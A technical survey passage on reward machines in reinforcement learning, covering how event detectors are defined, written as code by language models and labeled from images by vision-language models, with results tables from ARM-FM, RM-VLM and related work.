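Detector errors are a more serious drawback of adding events. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ detectors is wrong in a given frame is $1 - 0.99^n$. This is 3.9% for four detectors and 11.4% for twelve.

But many of these errors do no damage. In one experiment, Parac and Ardon flipped each of GeoGrid's five propositions with a probability of 0.5%, so about 2.5% of labels had an error. Episodes in their dataset averaged 47 steps, and roughly 70% of episodes of that length would contain at least one error. Yet when the machine treated every label as correct, the errors corrupted its state in only 15% of episodes on the task of visiting all six objects in color order, and in 11% on a task with triangles to avoid. In the other episodes with errors, the wrong labels presumably didn't trigger a wrong transition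 or block a right one. An extra proposition is therefore a risk mainly for machines whose transitions use it. When many tasks share a vocabulary, as in RM-VLM, each machine can ignore the propositions it doesn't need.

### Machines that allow only one route

Intermediate events can also make the task specification too narrow. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, point out that a policy can be optimal for a reward machine without being optimal for the task. In their example, an agent in a Minecraft-like grid world needs a bridge to reach some gold. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed.

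The agent can gather the two materials for either bridge in either order, so there are four routes. A machine built from a single sequence, such as wood, grass, toolshed, accepts one of them. A machine built from a partial-order plan, which fixes only the necessary order of steps, accepts both orders for one kind of bridge. If the plan is for the iron bridge, an agent standing between the grass and the toolshed gets no reward for taking the obvious route, which uses both.

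Varricchione and colleagues build a "permissive" machine from every partial-order plan for the goal. They prove that an optimal policy for this machine earns at least as much expected reward as an optimal policy for a machine based on any one of the plans. In their experiments on three tasks, agents with the permissive machine also earned more. They prove that the policy is optimal for the task itself if the description used for planning is "goal-adequate", meaning roughly that it captures every relevant feature of the environment. A description can therefore still be too coarse. If it had no proposition for grass, for example, the planner could not find the rope bridge.

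This flexibility requires a larger machine. A machine needs $n + 1$ states if the agent must collect $n$ items in a fixed order, but $2^n$ if any order is allowed, because its state must record which items the agent already has. For five items, that is 6 states versus 32. ARM-FM's instruction to use as few states as possible therefore favors machines with a single route.

The KeyCorridor machine has this problem. It leaves $u_0$ only when the agent stands in the purple doorway without a key. On a map where the key lay behind a green door, the agent could fetch it and open the red door while the machine stayed in $u_0$ and gave no reward. The agent would still receive the environment's own reward, but it would get none of the guidance that the person's correction was meant to provide.

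### Compound events and primitive propositions

The event `on_purple_door_and_has_key` is compound because its detector checks two conditions. The alternative is to define two primitive propositions, `on_purple_door` and `has_key`, and combine them with a formula on the transition. In the printed code for KeyCorridor, three detectors check for the key and two check for the purple door, so an error in either check would have to be fixed in more than one place. A new task that depended only on whether the agent was in the purple doorway would need another detector.

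The difference grows with the number of properties. To distinguish every combination of $k$ colors and $m$ shapes, a designer needs either $km$ compound events or $k + m$ primitive propositions. GeoGrid takes six compounds or five primitives, but ten colors and ten shapes would take 100 compounds or 20 primitives.

Primitives also adapt better to new objects. If someone adds a red square to GeoGrid, the formula "red" covers it without any change, but "red circle or red triangle" does not.

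Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for reusing primitives. They trained detectors for GeoGrid's three colors and two shapes on a fixed set of labeled episodes, then reused them for any machine over those five propositions. One machine requires a red triangle, then any green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. Their agents learned tasks requiring behavior that never appeared in the labeled episodes, while methods for learning the meaning of whole tasks failed. The experiments support building tasks from reusable parts, but they do not show how small those parts should be, because they did not compare primitive propositions with compound ones.

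The choice between primitive and compound events also changes which errors occur. Suppose the detectors for "red" and "circle" each miss 1% of true cases and give false alarms in 1% of the others, and their errors are independent. Together they recognize a red circle 98% of the time, compared with 99% for a single "red circle" detector with the same error rates. On an empty cell, they both give a false alarm 0.01% of the time, compared with 1% for the compound detector. Primitives can also make an error easier to detect, because a label with a color but no shape is impossible in GeoGrid.

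But primitives can fail to show which properties belong to the same object. They work in GeoGrid because the agent stands on at most one object at a time, so "red" and "circle" must describe the same object. If the agent could touch two objects at once, touching a red circle and a green triangle would produce the same label as touching a red triangle and a green circle. A task that rewarded only one of these pairs would violate the sufficiency condition, and compound events would be necessary. KeyCorridor doesn't have this problem because being in the purple doorway and holding a key both describe the agent.

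Neither coarse nor fine events are guaranteed to work on a changed map. The detector for any open door works whatever the door's color, but it can respond to the wrong door if there is a second one. The KeyCorridor events distinguish doors by color, so they fail if the colors change. An event that identifies the door by its role would be more robust. In MiniGrid, a key opens doors of its own color, so a detector could check whether the agent is holding a key and a door of the same color is open. This detector would ignore the blue closet door when the key was red, and it would still work if the designer changed the locked door and its key to green.

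## How do language models write detectors as code?

In ARM-FM, the language model writes the detectors after it has finished the reward machine. Each detector is a short Python function that looks up variables in the simulator and returns true or false. Such code takes little compute to run at every step, and a person can read it. But it needs a simulator that lets programs look up its variables, sometimes including ones the agent cannot see. Creus Castanyer and colleagues print 22 of these functions, for four grid-world tasks. Most of them work on the maps they were written for, but several test something other than what their names suggest.

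### From the machine to the functions

The model receives the finished machine, a list of variables that its code may read, and rules for the functions. It must write one function per event and none for `else`, each function may take only the current environment as its argument, and the answer must contain only code.

The prompt leaves out the mission, which is to pick up the key, unlock the door and reach the green square. Only the critic model, which reviews the functions afterwards, receives it. The critic reads the code to check that every event has a function with a matching name, that there are no extra functions, that the code accesses only permitted variables, and that the logic is right. It then either approves the code or lists the fixes needed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe no step that runs the functions before training begins.

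The results are simple programs. In plain words, the four functions for DoorKey are:

- `has_key`: the agent is carrying something, and it is a key.
- `not_has_key`: the statement above is false.
- `is_door_in_env_open`: some square of the grid contains an open door.
- `at_goal`: the square under the agent is a goal.

The other 18 functions are similar. Across all four tasks, 12 check only what the agent is carrying, four search the whole grid for a door, five check the square under the agent, and one, `entered_goal_room`, compares the agent's position with a fixed column number.

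GPT-4o also filled in a detail missing from the list in the DoorKey prompt, which gives the type names for keys and goals but not for doors. The code correctly tests for an object of type "door". MiniGrid's source code is public, so it was probably in GPT-4o's training data. With a private simulator, the model would have had to guess the name, and a wrong guess would have made the detector always return false.

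The critic's instructions forbid extra functions, but it accepted code for KeyCorridor that includes a function called `reached_goal`, which matches no event in the machine. The function may be left over from an earlier version of the machine, which a person had asked the model to revise. It does no harm because no transition uses it, but a few lines of code could catch this kind of mistake by comparing the names of the functions with the names of the events.

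### What the names suggest and what the code tests

The critic can confirm that a function has the right name much more easily than it can confirm that the function tests the right thing. These are some of the published detectors:

| Event | Task | What the name suggests | What the code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `has_box` | BlockedUnlockPickup | The agent is carrying a box | The same |
| `door_unlocked` | BlockedUnlockPickup | The agent has unlocked the locked door | Some door in the grid is not locked |
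| `got_key` | KeyCorridor | The agent has just picked up a key | The agent is carrying a key |
| `lost_y_key` | UnlockToUnlock | The agent had the yellow key and lost it | The agent is not carrying a yellow key |
| `door_y_opened` | UnlockToUnlock | The agent has just opened the yellow door | Some yellow door in the grid is open |
| `opened_red_door` | KeyCorridor | The agent has just opened the red door | The agent is standing in an open red doorway |

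The last two have almost the same name but behave differently. In MiniGrid, an agent opens a door from the square in front of it. `door_y_opened` searches the whole grid, so it becomes true at that moment. `opened_red_door` looks only at the square under the agent, so it stays false until the agent steps forward:

| What happens | Whole-grid search | Square under the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the door from the next square | True | False |
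| Agent steps into the doorway | True | True |
| Agent walks on into the room | True | False |
| Agent is far away and the door is still open | True | False |

The KeyCorridor machine therefore gives its reward of 0.5 when the agent enters the doorway, at least one step after it opens the door. Until then, the policy still receives the instruction for the previous machine state. If the agent opened the door and walked away, it would receive nothing. This does little harm here because the agent has to go through the door anyway. In a task that only required an open door, the same function could withhold a reward the agent had earned.

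`door_unlocked` has the opposite weakness. It works in BlockedUnlockPickup, where the only door starts out locked, but it would return true from the first step in KeyCorridor, which has side rooms that the agent can enter without a key. Anyone who wanted to reuse the function would have to read its code to find this problem, because it isn't clear from the name.

The detectors also hard-code colors. The functions for UnlockToUnlock check for yellow and red objects, and those for KeyCorridor check for a purple door and a red one. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the model a picture of the environment along with the task description, and the colors may come from that picture. If the simulator chose new colors for each episode, these detectors would fail in most episodes, even though they looked correct for the original picture.

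Many of the functions for UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor use an empty value when an object lacks a property such as color, which keeps training from crashing. But if the model misspelled the property's name, the code would still run without an error message. `got_y_key` would then always be false, and `lost_y_key`, which negates the same test, would always be true.

### When two events hold at once

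Creus Castanyer and colleagues define a labeling function that returns a single event symbol, but the generated code consists of separate functions, and several of them can return true at the same step. Other code must combine their outputs into one symbol. The paper does not print that code, though the rule it uses can affect which symbol the reward machine receives.

A rule that runs all the functions in the order they appear and returns the first event that holds would work badly in DoorKey, where `has_key` comes first. While the agent held the key, the rule would return `has_key` at every step, so the machine in $u_1$ would not receive the event for the open door and could not advance until the agent dropped the key.

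A better rule is to check only the events on transitions out of the current machine state. In $u_1$, those are the open door and the missing key, so `has_key` is ignored. Creus Castanyer and colleagues probably used a similar rule, because they report that their agent learned to collect all the subgoal rewards in UnlockToUnlock. Under the first rule, the agent would have had to drop each key after opening a door.

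The better rule still needs an order of priority when two events on transitions out of the same machine state are true at once. This order rarely matters in the grid worlds. For example, state $u_2$ of the KeyCorridor machine has one transition for the purple doorway and another for the red doorway, and the agent cannot stand in both.

The machine for Meta-World, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has real conflicts. Its first state, $u_0$, has two transitions:

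- `near_object` leads to $u_1$, with a reward of 0.2.
- `grasp_success` leads to $u_2$, with a reward of 0.4.

A gripper that is holding an object is also near it, so `grasp_success` and `near_object` can both be true in $u_0$. If the program checks `grasp_success` first, the machine goes straight to $u_2$ and the robot receives 0.4. If it checks `near_object` first, the machine goes to $u_1$ and reaches $u_2$ a step later, and the robot receives 0.6 in total.

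The gripper usually comes near the object before grasping it, so the machine is already in $u_1$ when the gripper grasps the object. But when the robot loses its grip in $u_2$, the machine returns to $u_0$. If the grip fails for a single step and then recovers, both events hold in $u_0$ at the next step.

The conflict in $u_2$ is more serious. If the robot lets go of the object just as it reaches its target, `not_grasp_success` and `success` can both hold. Checking `success` first completes the task, but checking `not_grasp_success` first sends the machine back to $u_0$. That state has no transition for `success`, so the robot would have to pick the object up again before the machine could register that the task was done. The printed list has `near_object` before `grasp_success` and `not_grasp_success` before `success`, so a program that checked events in that order would send the machine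 back to $u_0$ when both events held in $u_2$.

The critic that reviews the machine is not instructed to look for such conflicts. In RM-VLM, the same pair of transitions would make the machine non-deterministic and therefore malformed, unless the designer changed the first formula to "near the object and not grasping it". In ARM-FM, the model would need a new compound event, or the designer would have to rank the events. A program could find the conflicts by running the detectors on recorded episodes and listing every step at which two events hold that lead from the same machine state to different states.

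### Conditions and changes

"The agent has the key" is a condition, which can stay true for many steps. "The agent has just picked up the key" is a change, which is true for only one. If $c_t$ means that a condition holds at step $t$, the change from false to true is

$$c_t \wedge \neg c_{t-1}$$

and detecting it requires both the current step and the previous one.

The prompts in ARM-FM are inconsistent about whether an event is a condition being true or a condition becoming true. The instructions for writing the functions specify code that returns true if the condition "holds in the current state", while the critic's instructions specify code that returns true exactly when the predicate "becomes true". A function that receives only the current environment cannot meet the second requirement, because MiniGrid does not store whether the agent had the key one step earlier. The functions also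 do not receive the action, which is an input to the paper's formal labeling function.

All 22 published functions test conditions, but eleven have names that describe changes, with words such as "got", "lost", "opened" and "reached". For example, KeyCorridor's `got_key` performs the same test as DoorKey's `has_key`.

This usually works because the machine state supplies the missing memory. `has_key` stays true for as long as the agent carries the key, but the DoorKey machine gives a reward for it only in $u_0$, and it leaves $u_0$ the first time the event holds. The trouble starts when two successive transitions depend on the same condition. Suppose a designer wants the agent to visit a green square twice, and writes a machine that moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ on the first visit and from $u_1$ to $u_2$ on the second. In MiniGrid, turning takes a step and leaves the agent where it is:

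| Step | What happens | Agent is on the square | Agent has just arrived | Machine using the condition | Machine using the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent steps onto the square | True | True | $u_0 \to u_1$ | $u_0 \to u_1$ |
| 2 | Agent turns left | True | False | $u_1 \to u_2$ | stays in $u_1$ |
| 3 | Agent turns left again | True | False | stays in $u_2$ | stays in $u_1$ |
| 4 | Agent steps off | False | False | stays in $u_2$ | stays in $u_1$ |
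| 5 | Agent steps back on | True | True | stays in $u_2$ | $u_1 \to u_2$ |

With the condition, the agent completes the task by turning around once on the square. If the machine instead rewarded a transition that returned to the same state, the agent would receive that reward at every step for standing still.

A condition can also fire a transition early if it became true before the machine reached the relevant state. For example, if the agent has left a door open, the machine will advance as soon as it reaches a state that checks for an open door. Sometimes the designer wants this. If the task only requires an open door, there is no reason to make the agent close and reopen it.

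Detecting only changes would cause the opposite problem. If the agent opened the door before the machine reached the state that depends on that event, the detector would already have returned true and gone back to false, and the machine might stay in that state because the door might not be opened again. A detector that missed a change also couldn't detect it later, while one that missed a condition could still detect it on the next step.

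The designer can use detectors that check conditions to detect a change by adding a state to the reward machine. In the green square example, the machine would wait for the first visit, then for the agent to be off the square, and then for the second visit. The detectors stay the same, although ARM-FM's instruction to use as few states as possible discourages this approach. The designer could instead give each function the previous environment state as well, which the labeling function of Toro Icarte and colleagues already takes as an input.

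Either way, someone has to decide whether each event name refers to a lasting condition or a momentary change. In one of their prompts, Parac, Ardon and colleagues have the language model sort propositions into these two kinds. ARM-FM has no such step, and for some of its tasks the published material doesn't show which kind is meant. The Craftium machine, for example, has events called `get_wood` and `get_stone`, but the paper does not include their code. If `get_stone` tests whether the agent has stone, an agent that collected stone before wood would advance twice in quick succession once it had the wood. If it tests whether the agent has just picked up stone, the same agent would have to collect more stone after getting the wood.

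### The evaluation on 1,000 tasks

Creus Castanyer and colleagues evaluated both the detectors and the machines on 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. They tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and used Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge the output. No person corrected the output.

Besides showing an advantage for larger models, the results suggest that designing the machine and writing the code take partly separate skills. Mistral-Small did better at the structure of the machine than at the detectors. This is plausible because a model can work out a sensible order of subgoals from the task description but needs exact knowledge of the simulator to write the code. Creus Castanyer and colleagues show the scores in a bar chart and discuss them only in general terms.

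The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores, because it can still be right if the judge scores every model too high or too low. But the judge and some of the candidates were Qwen models, so the judge might have favored code written in a familiar style or missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

Running the code can also settle some questions that reading it leaves open. Many tasks in XLand-MiniGrid depend on direction, such as putting one object directly above another, as do eight of its 14 kinds of goal and eight of its 11 kinds of rule. Grid worlds commonly number their rows from the top, so "above" means a smaller row number. A detector that adds 1 where it should subtract 1 looks almost identical to a correct one, but running it on a single frame with the objects in a known arrangement would expose the mistake.

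Timing is even harder to judge from the code. In one type of XLand-MiniGrid rule, an object turns into a different object when the agent picks it up. Suppose a blue pyramid turns into a red circle this way, and the machine has an event for holding the blue pyramid. A detector that checks whether the agent is carrying a blue pyramid matches the event's name. But if the simulator replaces the pyramid within the same step, the agent is never carrying it when the detector runs, and the machine never leaves the state that requires this event. A recording of one successful episode would show that the event never occurred.

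Other researchers do run the code that a model writes, but their tests are modest. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language model writes several candidate reward functions in Python, and a program checks that each one runs and returns output of the right shape and type. If a candidate fails, the model receives the result and fixes the code. These tests would catch a crash or a function that returned text instead of true or false, but not the late reward for the red door or the pyramid that disappears, because in those last two cases the code runs and returns a valid answer.

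To find those faults, a tester needs episodes with a known correct label for every step. The tester can run every detector on every step, count the disagreements, and check that the machine reaches its final state in the successful episodes but not in the failed ones. Some checks don't need correct labels. In a successful episode, every event on the path to the final state should occur at least once, and `has_key` and `not_has_key` should always have opposite values. The episodes also have to include situations in which a detector could fail. Recordings from DoorKey, which has only one door, would never show that its door detector responds to any open door.

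Training an agent also tests the code, but less precisely. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on ten of these tasks at once, and it usually succeeded, so those detectors were at least good enough to learn from. However, the environment's own reward for finishing the task could have made up for a detector that was late or occasionally wrong. The judge's verdict is the only evidence that the detectors for the other 990 or so tasks work.

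GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote all of the ARM-FM detectors outside XLand-MiniGrid. Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, but only to write reward machines, so their results don't show how much better a recent model would be at writing detectors. A stronger model would be less likely to leave in an unused function or to look for an open door at the agent's own position. It would still have to write each function without access to the previous step, and these prompts don't specify which event should take precedence when the robot lets go of the object at the target.

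## How do vision-language models detect events in images?

A robot with only a camera can't read a simulator variable to check whether a drawer is open, so it has to detect events from images. RM-VLM gives a vision-language model the frames of a recorded episode and one proposition, and the model identifies the frames in which the proposition holds. The labels were nearly perfect for some propositions and close to guesswork for others. Agents trained with these labels still did far better than agents rewarded according to a model's judgment of the whole task.

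### How RM-VLM labels a recording

Parac and Ardon start with recorded episodes that contain images and actions but no rewards or labels. They send a separate query to Gemma-4-31B for each episode and each proposition. For two of their three environments, the query contains:

- a description of the scene, which a person writes once per environment;
- a question that defines the proposition;
- one reference image in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false;
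- the frames of the episode, numbered and in order.

For each frame, the model has to write a short analysis of the visual evidence and then answer 1 or 0. A program collects the answers into labels.

Some of the questions are very short, such as "Is the drawer open?", but the scene descriptions give the model much more help. According to the description for OGBench-Scene, the simulated robot arm, a lock button is red when its drawer or window is locked, and the handle of an open window sits low in the frame, near the buttons. The description also includes a rule that the cube must be inside the drawer if it is not visible, which the model could not determine from the image alone.

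MiniWorld-Pickup needs a different query because its propositions, such as "a red object was just picked up", are true for a single step and can't be seen in a single image. Parac and Ardon instead ask the model for the frame at which each of the six objects disappears. An object may be out of view only because the agent has turned away, so they tell the model to look for one that vanishes while the camera stays still. A program then uses the record of the agent's actions to move each reported disappearance to the nearest `pickup` action within four frames.

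A model can also detect changes by labeling one step at a time, with the previous step as context. In the planning system described in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the model receives the previous image, its labels and the action taken since. It can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the system counts "unknown" as false.

### How accurate the labels were

The three environments pose different visual problems. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid seen from above, with an orange cell for the agent and six colored shapes. OGBench-Scene shows a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. MiniWorld-Pickup shows a room from the agent's own viewpoint, so most of the room is often out of sight.

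Parac and Ardon compared the model's labels with the correct labels from the simulators. In the table, precision is the share of reported positives that were correct, and the true positive rate is the share of real positives that the model found. All figures are percentages.

| Environment | Proposition | Frames where it holds | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
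| GeoGrid | On a red object | 5.5 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 98.9 |
| | On a green object | 5.1 | 99.7 | 95.1 | 98.7 |
| | On a blue object | 5.1 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 99.1 |
| | On a circle | 4.3 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 98.7 |
| | On a triangle | 11.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| OGBench-Scene | Drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| | Window unlocked | 54.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| | Drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 |
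| | Window fully open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
| | Cube in drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | Picked up a red object | 0.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| | Picked up a green object | 0.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| | Picked up a blue object | 0.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.8 |
| | Picked up a box | 1.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| | Picked up a ball | 1.4 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 97.4 |

Accuracy can be misleading when a proposition rarely holds. In MiniWorld-Pickup, a detector that always output "no" would be about 99% accurate but would miss every pickup. Precision and the true positive rate are more informative for this task, and both are high.

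The model's accuracy at detecting a fully open window was 59.0%, lower than the 63.9% it would have achieved by answering "no" for every frame. The published figures imply that it answered "yes" in 40% of the frames where the window was fully open and in 30% of those where it wasn't. It found most of the open drawers but also reported a closed drawer as open in about a third of the frames.

These two propositions depend on the position of a sliding panel, while a locked drawer or window has a red handle. The window question is especially hard because a partly open window counts as "no". Parac and Ardon also labeled only every tenth frame in this environment and filled in the labels between them. This can't be the main cause of the lower accuracy, because the same procedure was at least 97% accurate for the other three propositions.

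### From labels to training

Once the recordings have labels, a program can run any reward machine over them to compute the machine states and rewards. The agent then learns offline, from the recordings alone. Every task reuses the same labels, so labeling happens only once. For OGBench-Scene, it took about 70 GPU-hours, while each training run took about four.

The trained policy also needs labels when it acts, so Parac and Ardon distill the vision-language model by training a small neural network to reproduce its labels from low-resolution images. This classifier labels the test episodes in all three environments. In MiniWorld-Pickup, it also supplies the labels for offline training and runs only when the agent takes the `pickup` action.

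A classifier that needs little compute matters even more in online training, where the agent learns while acting. The vision-language model took roughly 30 GPU-hours to label GeoGrid's 46,890 recorded transitions. At that rate, it would need about 6,400 GPU-hours to label an online run of 10 million steps. With the classifier, the whole run took about three GPU-hours.

The GeoGrid classifier was more accurate than the model it learned from, with every figure at 99.8% or above. This is probably because GeoGrid has only ten layouts and 64 positions for the agent, so there are 640 possible images. Each appears about 73 times in the recordings on average. If the model usually labeled an image correctly, the classifier could learn the correct label despite occasional mistakes.

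Distillation cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. In OGBench-Scene, the classifier improved on the drawer (from 74.6% to 81.7%) but not on the window (58.3%).

In online training on GeoGrid, agents with this classifier did as well as agents whose classifier had learned from correct labels, as in Li and colleagues' method. This is unsurprising, since the two classifiers must have been almost identical. Parac and Ardon tested online training only on GeoGrid, where agents could see only the 640 images. An agent in a more varied environment might reach situations that the recordings don't cover, and the classifier could fail there.

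### Success rates

The main experiments compare RM-VLM with three offline methods that have no reward machine:

- **Behavior cloning** imitates the actions in the recordings and uses no reward.
- **Progress estimation** has the vision-language model estimate how much of the task is complete in each frame, from 0 to 100%, and uses the estimate as a reward. The method comes from Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They shuffle the frames because models that see a video in order tend to give steadily rising scores, whatever happens in it.
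- **Success detection** has the model name the first frame in which the whole task is complete, and the agent receives a reward there.

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on human judgments to answer whether an agent had succeeded. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) computed how closely an image matched a description of the goal, and counted the goal as reached if the score passed a threshold. Parac and Ardon only ask Gemma a written question, without extra training or a similarity threshold.

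The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over five training runs. For the repeated GeoGrid task, the score is the number of completed cycles relative to that of an agent trained with correct labels.

| Task | Behavior cloning | Progress estimation | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid** | | | | |
| Three triangles in order | 0.22 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
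| The same, repeatedly | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| All six objects, in color order | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Three colors in order, never a triangle | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| **OGBench-Scene** | | | | |
| Open drawer and window | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Close and lock both | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.18 |
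| Cube in drawer | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.04 |
| **MiniWorld-Pickup** | | | | |
| Three boxes in order | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.08 |
| All six objects, in color order | 0.25 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.07 |
| Three balls in order, never a box | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
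| Ball, box, another ball | 0.37 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |

RM-VLM had the highest mean on every task, usually by much more than the spread between runs. Adding progress estimates for individual propositions to its reward made little difference to the final results.

The exact rates depend on the learning algorithm. When Parac and Ardon repeated the OGBench-Scene tasks with a different algorithm, RM-VLM's rate rose from 0.53 to 0.92 on closing and locking, and fell from 0.87 to 0.61 on putting the cube in the drawer. RM-VLM still beat all three alternatives on every task.

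Agents learned to open the window despite a poor window detector, partly because RM-VLM keeps a belief over machine states. One wrong label therefore does not necessarily change the machine's state.

This evidence is limited mainly because the agents used the experts' propositions and reward machines, so the success rates don't measure how well events chosen by a language model would work. Experts also wrote the label priors, which estimate how likely each label is in each machine state.

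The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the detectors, because the other methods received only the task in words, while RM-VLM had an expert's breakdown of it. Nor does it include an agent with a perfect reward for the whole task but no machine, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from faulty judgments by the vision-language model.

On the cube task, success detection scored 0.02 and RM-VLM scored 0.87, even though success should have been easy to recognize. The task is complete when the cube is in the drawer, and the model labeled that proposition with 99.3% accuracy. Much of the difference may come from the rewards that RM-VLM's agent also received for progress through the machine, such as unlocking and opening the drawer. The success detector also had no reference images and could identify only one frame in each recording of about 1,000 steps.

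### Is one proposition easier to detect than a whole task?

Detecting a single event is probably easier for a model than judging a whole task. A model can tell whether an agent is on a red object from one image, but to judge whether the agent has visited six objects in the right order, it must find every visit, remember the order and check it against the rule. A person can also illustrate a single proposition with one true and one false example, which would be hard to do for a task that unfolds over many frames.

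Parac and Ardon tested one part of this explanation on GeoGrid. The task was to reach a red object or a triangle, and they collected 200 episodes in which the agent took an optimal route to either goal. In one condition, the model estimated progress on the combined "or" task. In the other, it estimated progress towards each goal separately, and a program took the higher estimate for each frame. They scored each condition by the rank correlation between the estimates and the order of the frames, where 1 means the estimates rose throughout the episode.

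The separate queries scored 0.944 and the combined query scored 0.931, each with a standard error of 0.010. The difference is too small to show that separate queries are better, so Parac and Ardon conclude only that splitting the question loses no accuracy.

This test is also narrow. It measures progress estimates instead of yes-or-no detection, and both scores are near the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement. A question with two alternatives is much simpler than the six-object task. Separate queries might help more with longer instructions, but the experiment provides no evidence for that. The same set of experiments found a much larger benefit from tracking completed subgoals, so memory is a better-supported explanation for RM-VLM's advantage.

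Evidence from robot planning is mixed. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a vision-language model to control an agent. In the first, the model chose the actions. In the second, the model answered yes-or-no questions about propositions, such as whether the agent was holding a bowl, and a conventional planning program chose the actions. The comparison used 75 block-stacking and 75 household tasks, and averaged the results over several models and prompts.

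Asking the model about propositions solved 46% of the block-stacking tasks, compared with 9% when the model chose the actions. In the household tasks, asking about propositions solved 5% and letting the model choose actions solved 34%. Merler and colleagues attribute this reversal to the robot's limited view and to errors that accumulate over many questions. If each answer were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all 20 answers needed for a plan would be right only 36% of the time. A model choosing actions can also rely on general knowledge about households.

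These agents followed plans and did not learn from rewards, so the figures don't apply directly to reward machines. They suggest, however, that models detect propositions best when the image shows everything relevant. Merler and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from having the models reason in writing before answering. RM-VLM's prompt requires a written analysis for every frame, which may add computation without improving the labels.

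### Image similarity as a direct reward

Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that a detector in ARM-FM could be a query to another model, but they used only code. They did test a vision-language model in a different role, as a replacement for the whole reward function. The model was CLIP, which converts images and text into vectors and places matching pairs close together. If $x(s)$ is the vector for an image of state $s$ and $y$ is the vector for a description of the goal, the basic reward is their cosine similarity:

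$$R(s) = \frac{x(s) \cdot y}{\lVert x(s) \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The method comes from *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023). Creus Castanyer and colleagues also used its optional refinement, in which a second description covers the ordinary situation before the task is done and the reward gives more weight to differences between the two descriptions. For DoorKey, the goal description was that the red triangle had opened the door and reached the green square. The second description was that the agent was far from the goal and had not picked up a key or opened a door.

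The agents made no progress on any of the three MiniGrid tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that CLIP is poor at spatial reasoning and has trouble with abstract images. Rocamonde and colleagues' earlier results support the point about abstract images. They could not train an agent to drive a simple drawn car up a hill, but when they added realistic textures to the car and the hill, agents succeeded every time for most settings of the refinement.

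The goal descriptions may have contributed to the failure. Rocamonde and colleagues succeeded with a simulated humanoid on tasks such as kneeling, which a single image can show. The goal description for UnlockToUnlock is that the agent has picked up both keys and opened both doors, which a picture of the final position doesn't fully show.

The failed baseline is weak evidence against using vision-language models to detect events in MiniGrid. It used CLIP to compute one similarity score for a long description and didn't test whether CLIP could detect a particular event. GeoGrid's images are also abstract, and Gemma labeled them almost perfectly when given a scene description and examples.

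### An object detector with an "uncertain" answer

Before RM-VLM, *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2023) combined an automaton built from a language model's output with propositions read from images. GPT-4 lists the steps of a task and the conditions before and after each action, and an algorithm turns these into an automaton. The automaton chooses the agent's actions directly, so the agent receives no reward and does not learn.

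An object detector called Grounded-SAM evaluates the propositions. It searches an image for whatever a piece of text describes and returns a confidence score. Yang and colleagues treat a proposition as true if its score is above 0.45 and false if it is below 0.2. Anything in between is "uncertain", and the automaton stays in its current state and takes no action.

In a road-crossing example, the detector mistook a red light for a green one, with a score of 0.4. The automaton waited because the score fell in the uncertain range. A system that accepted the detection regardless of its score could have started to cross.

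They chose the thresholds by testing the detector on a set of driving images. With these settings, 98.3% of its "true" answers and 97.5% of its "false" answers were correct. They use the lower figure to bound the probability that the controller obeys a safety rule, provided that it would obey the rule with perfect detection. If a run uses $N$ answers that are not "uncertain", the bound is

$$0.975^N$$

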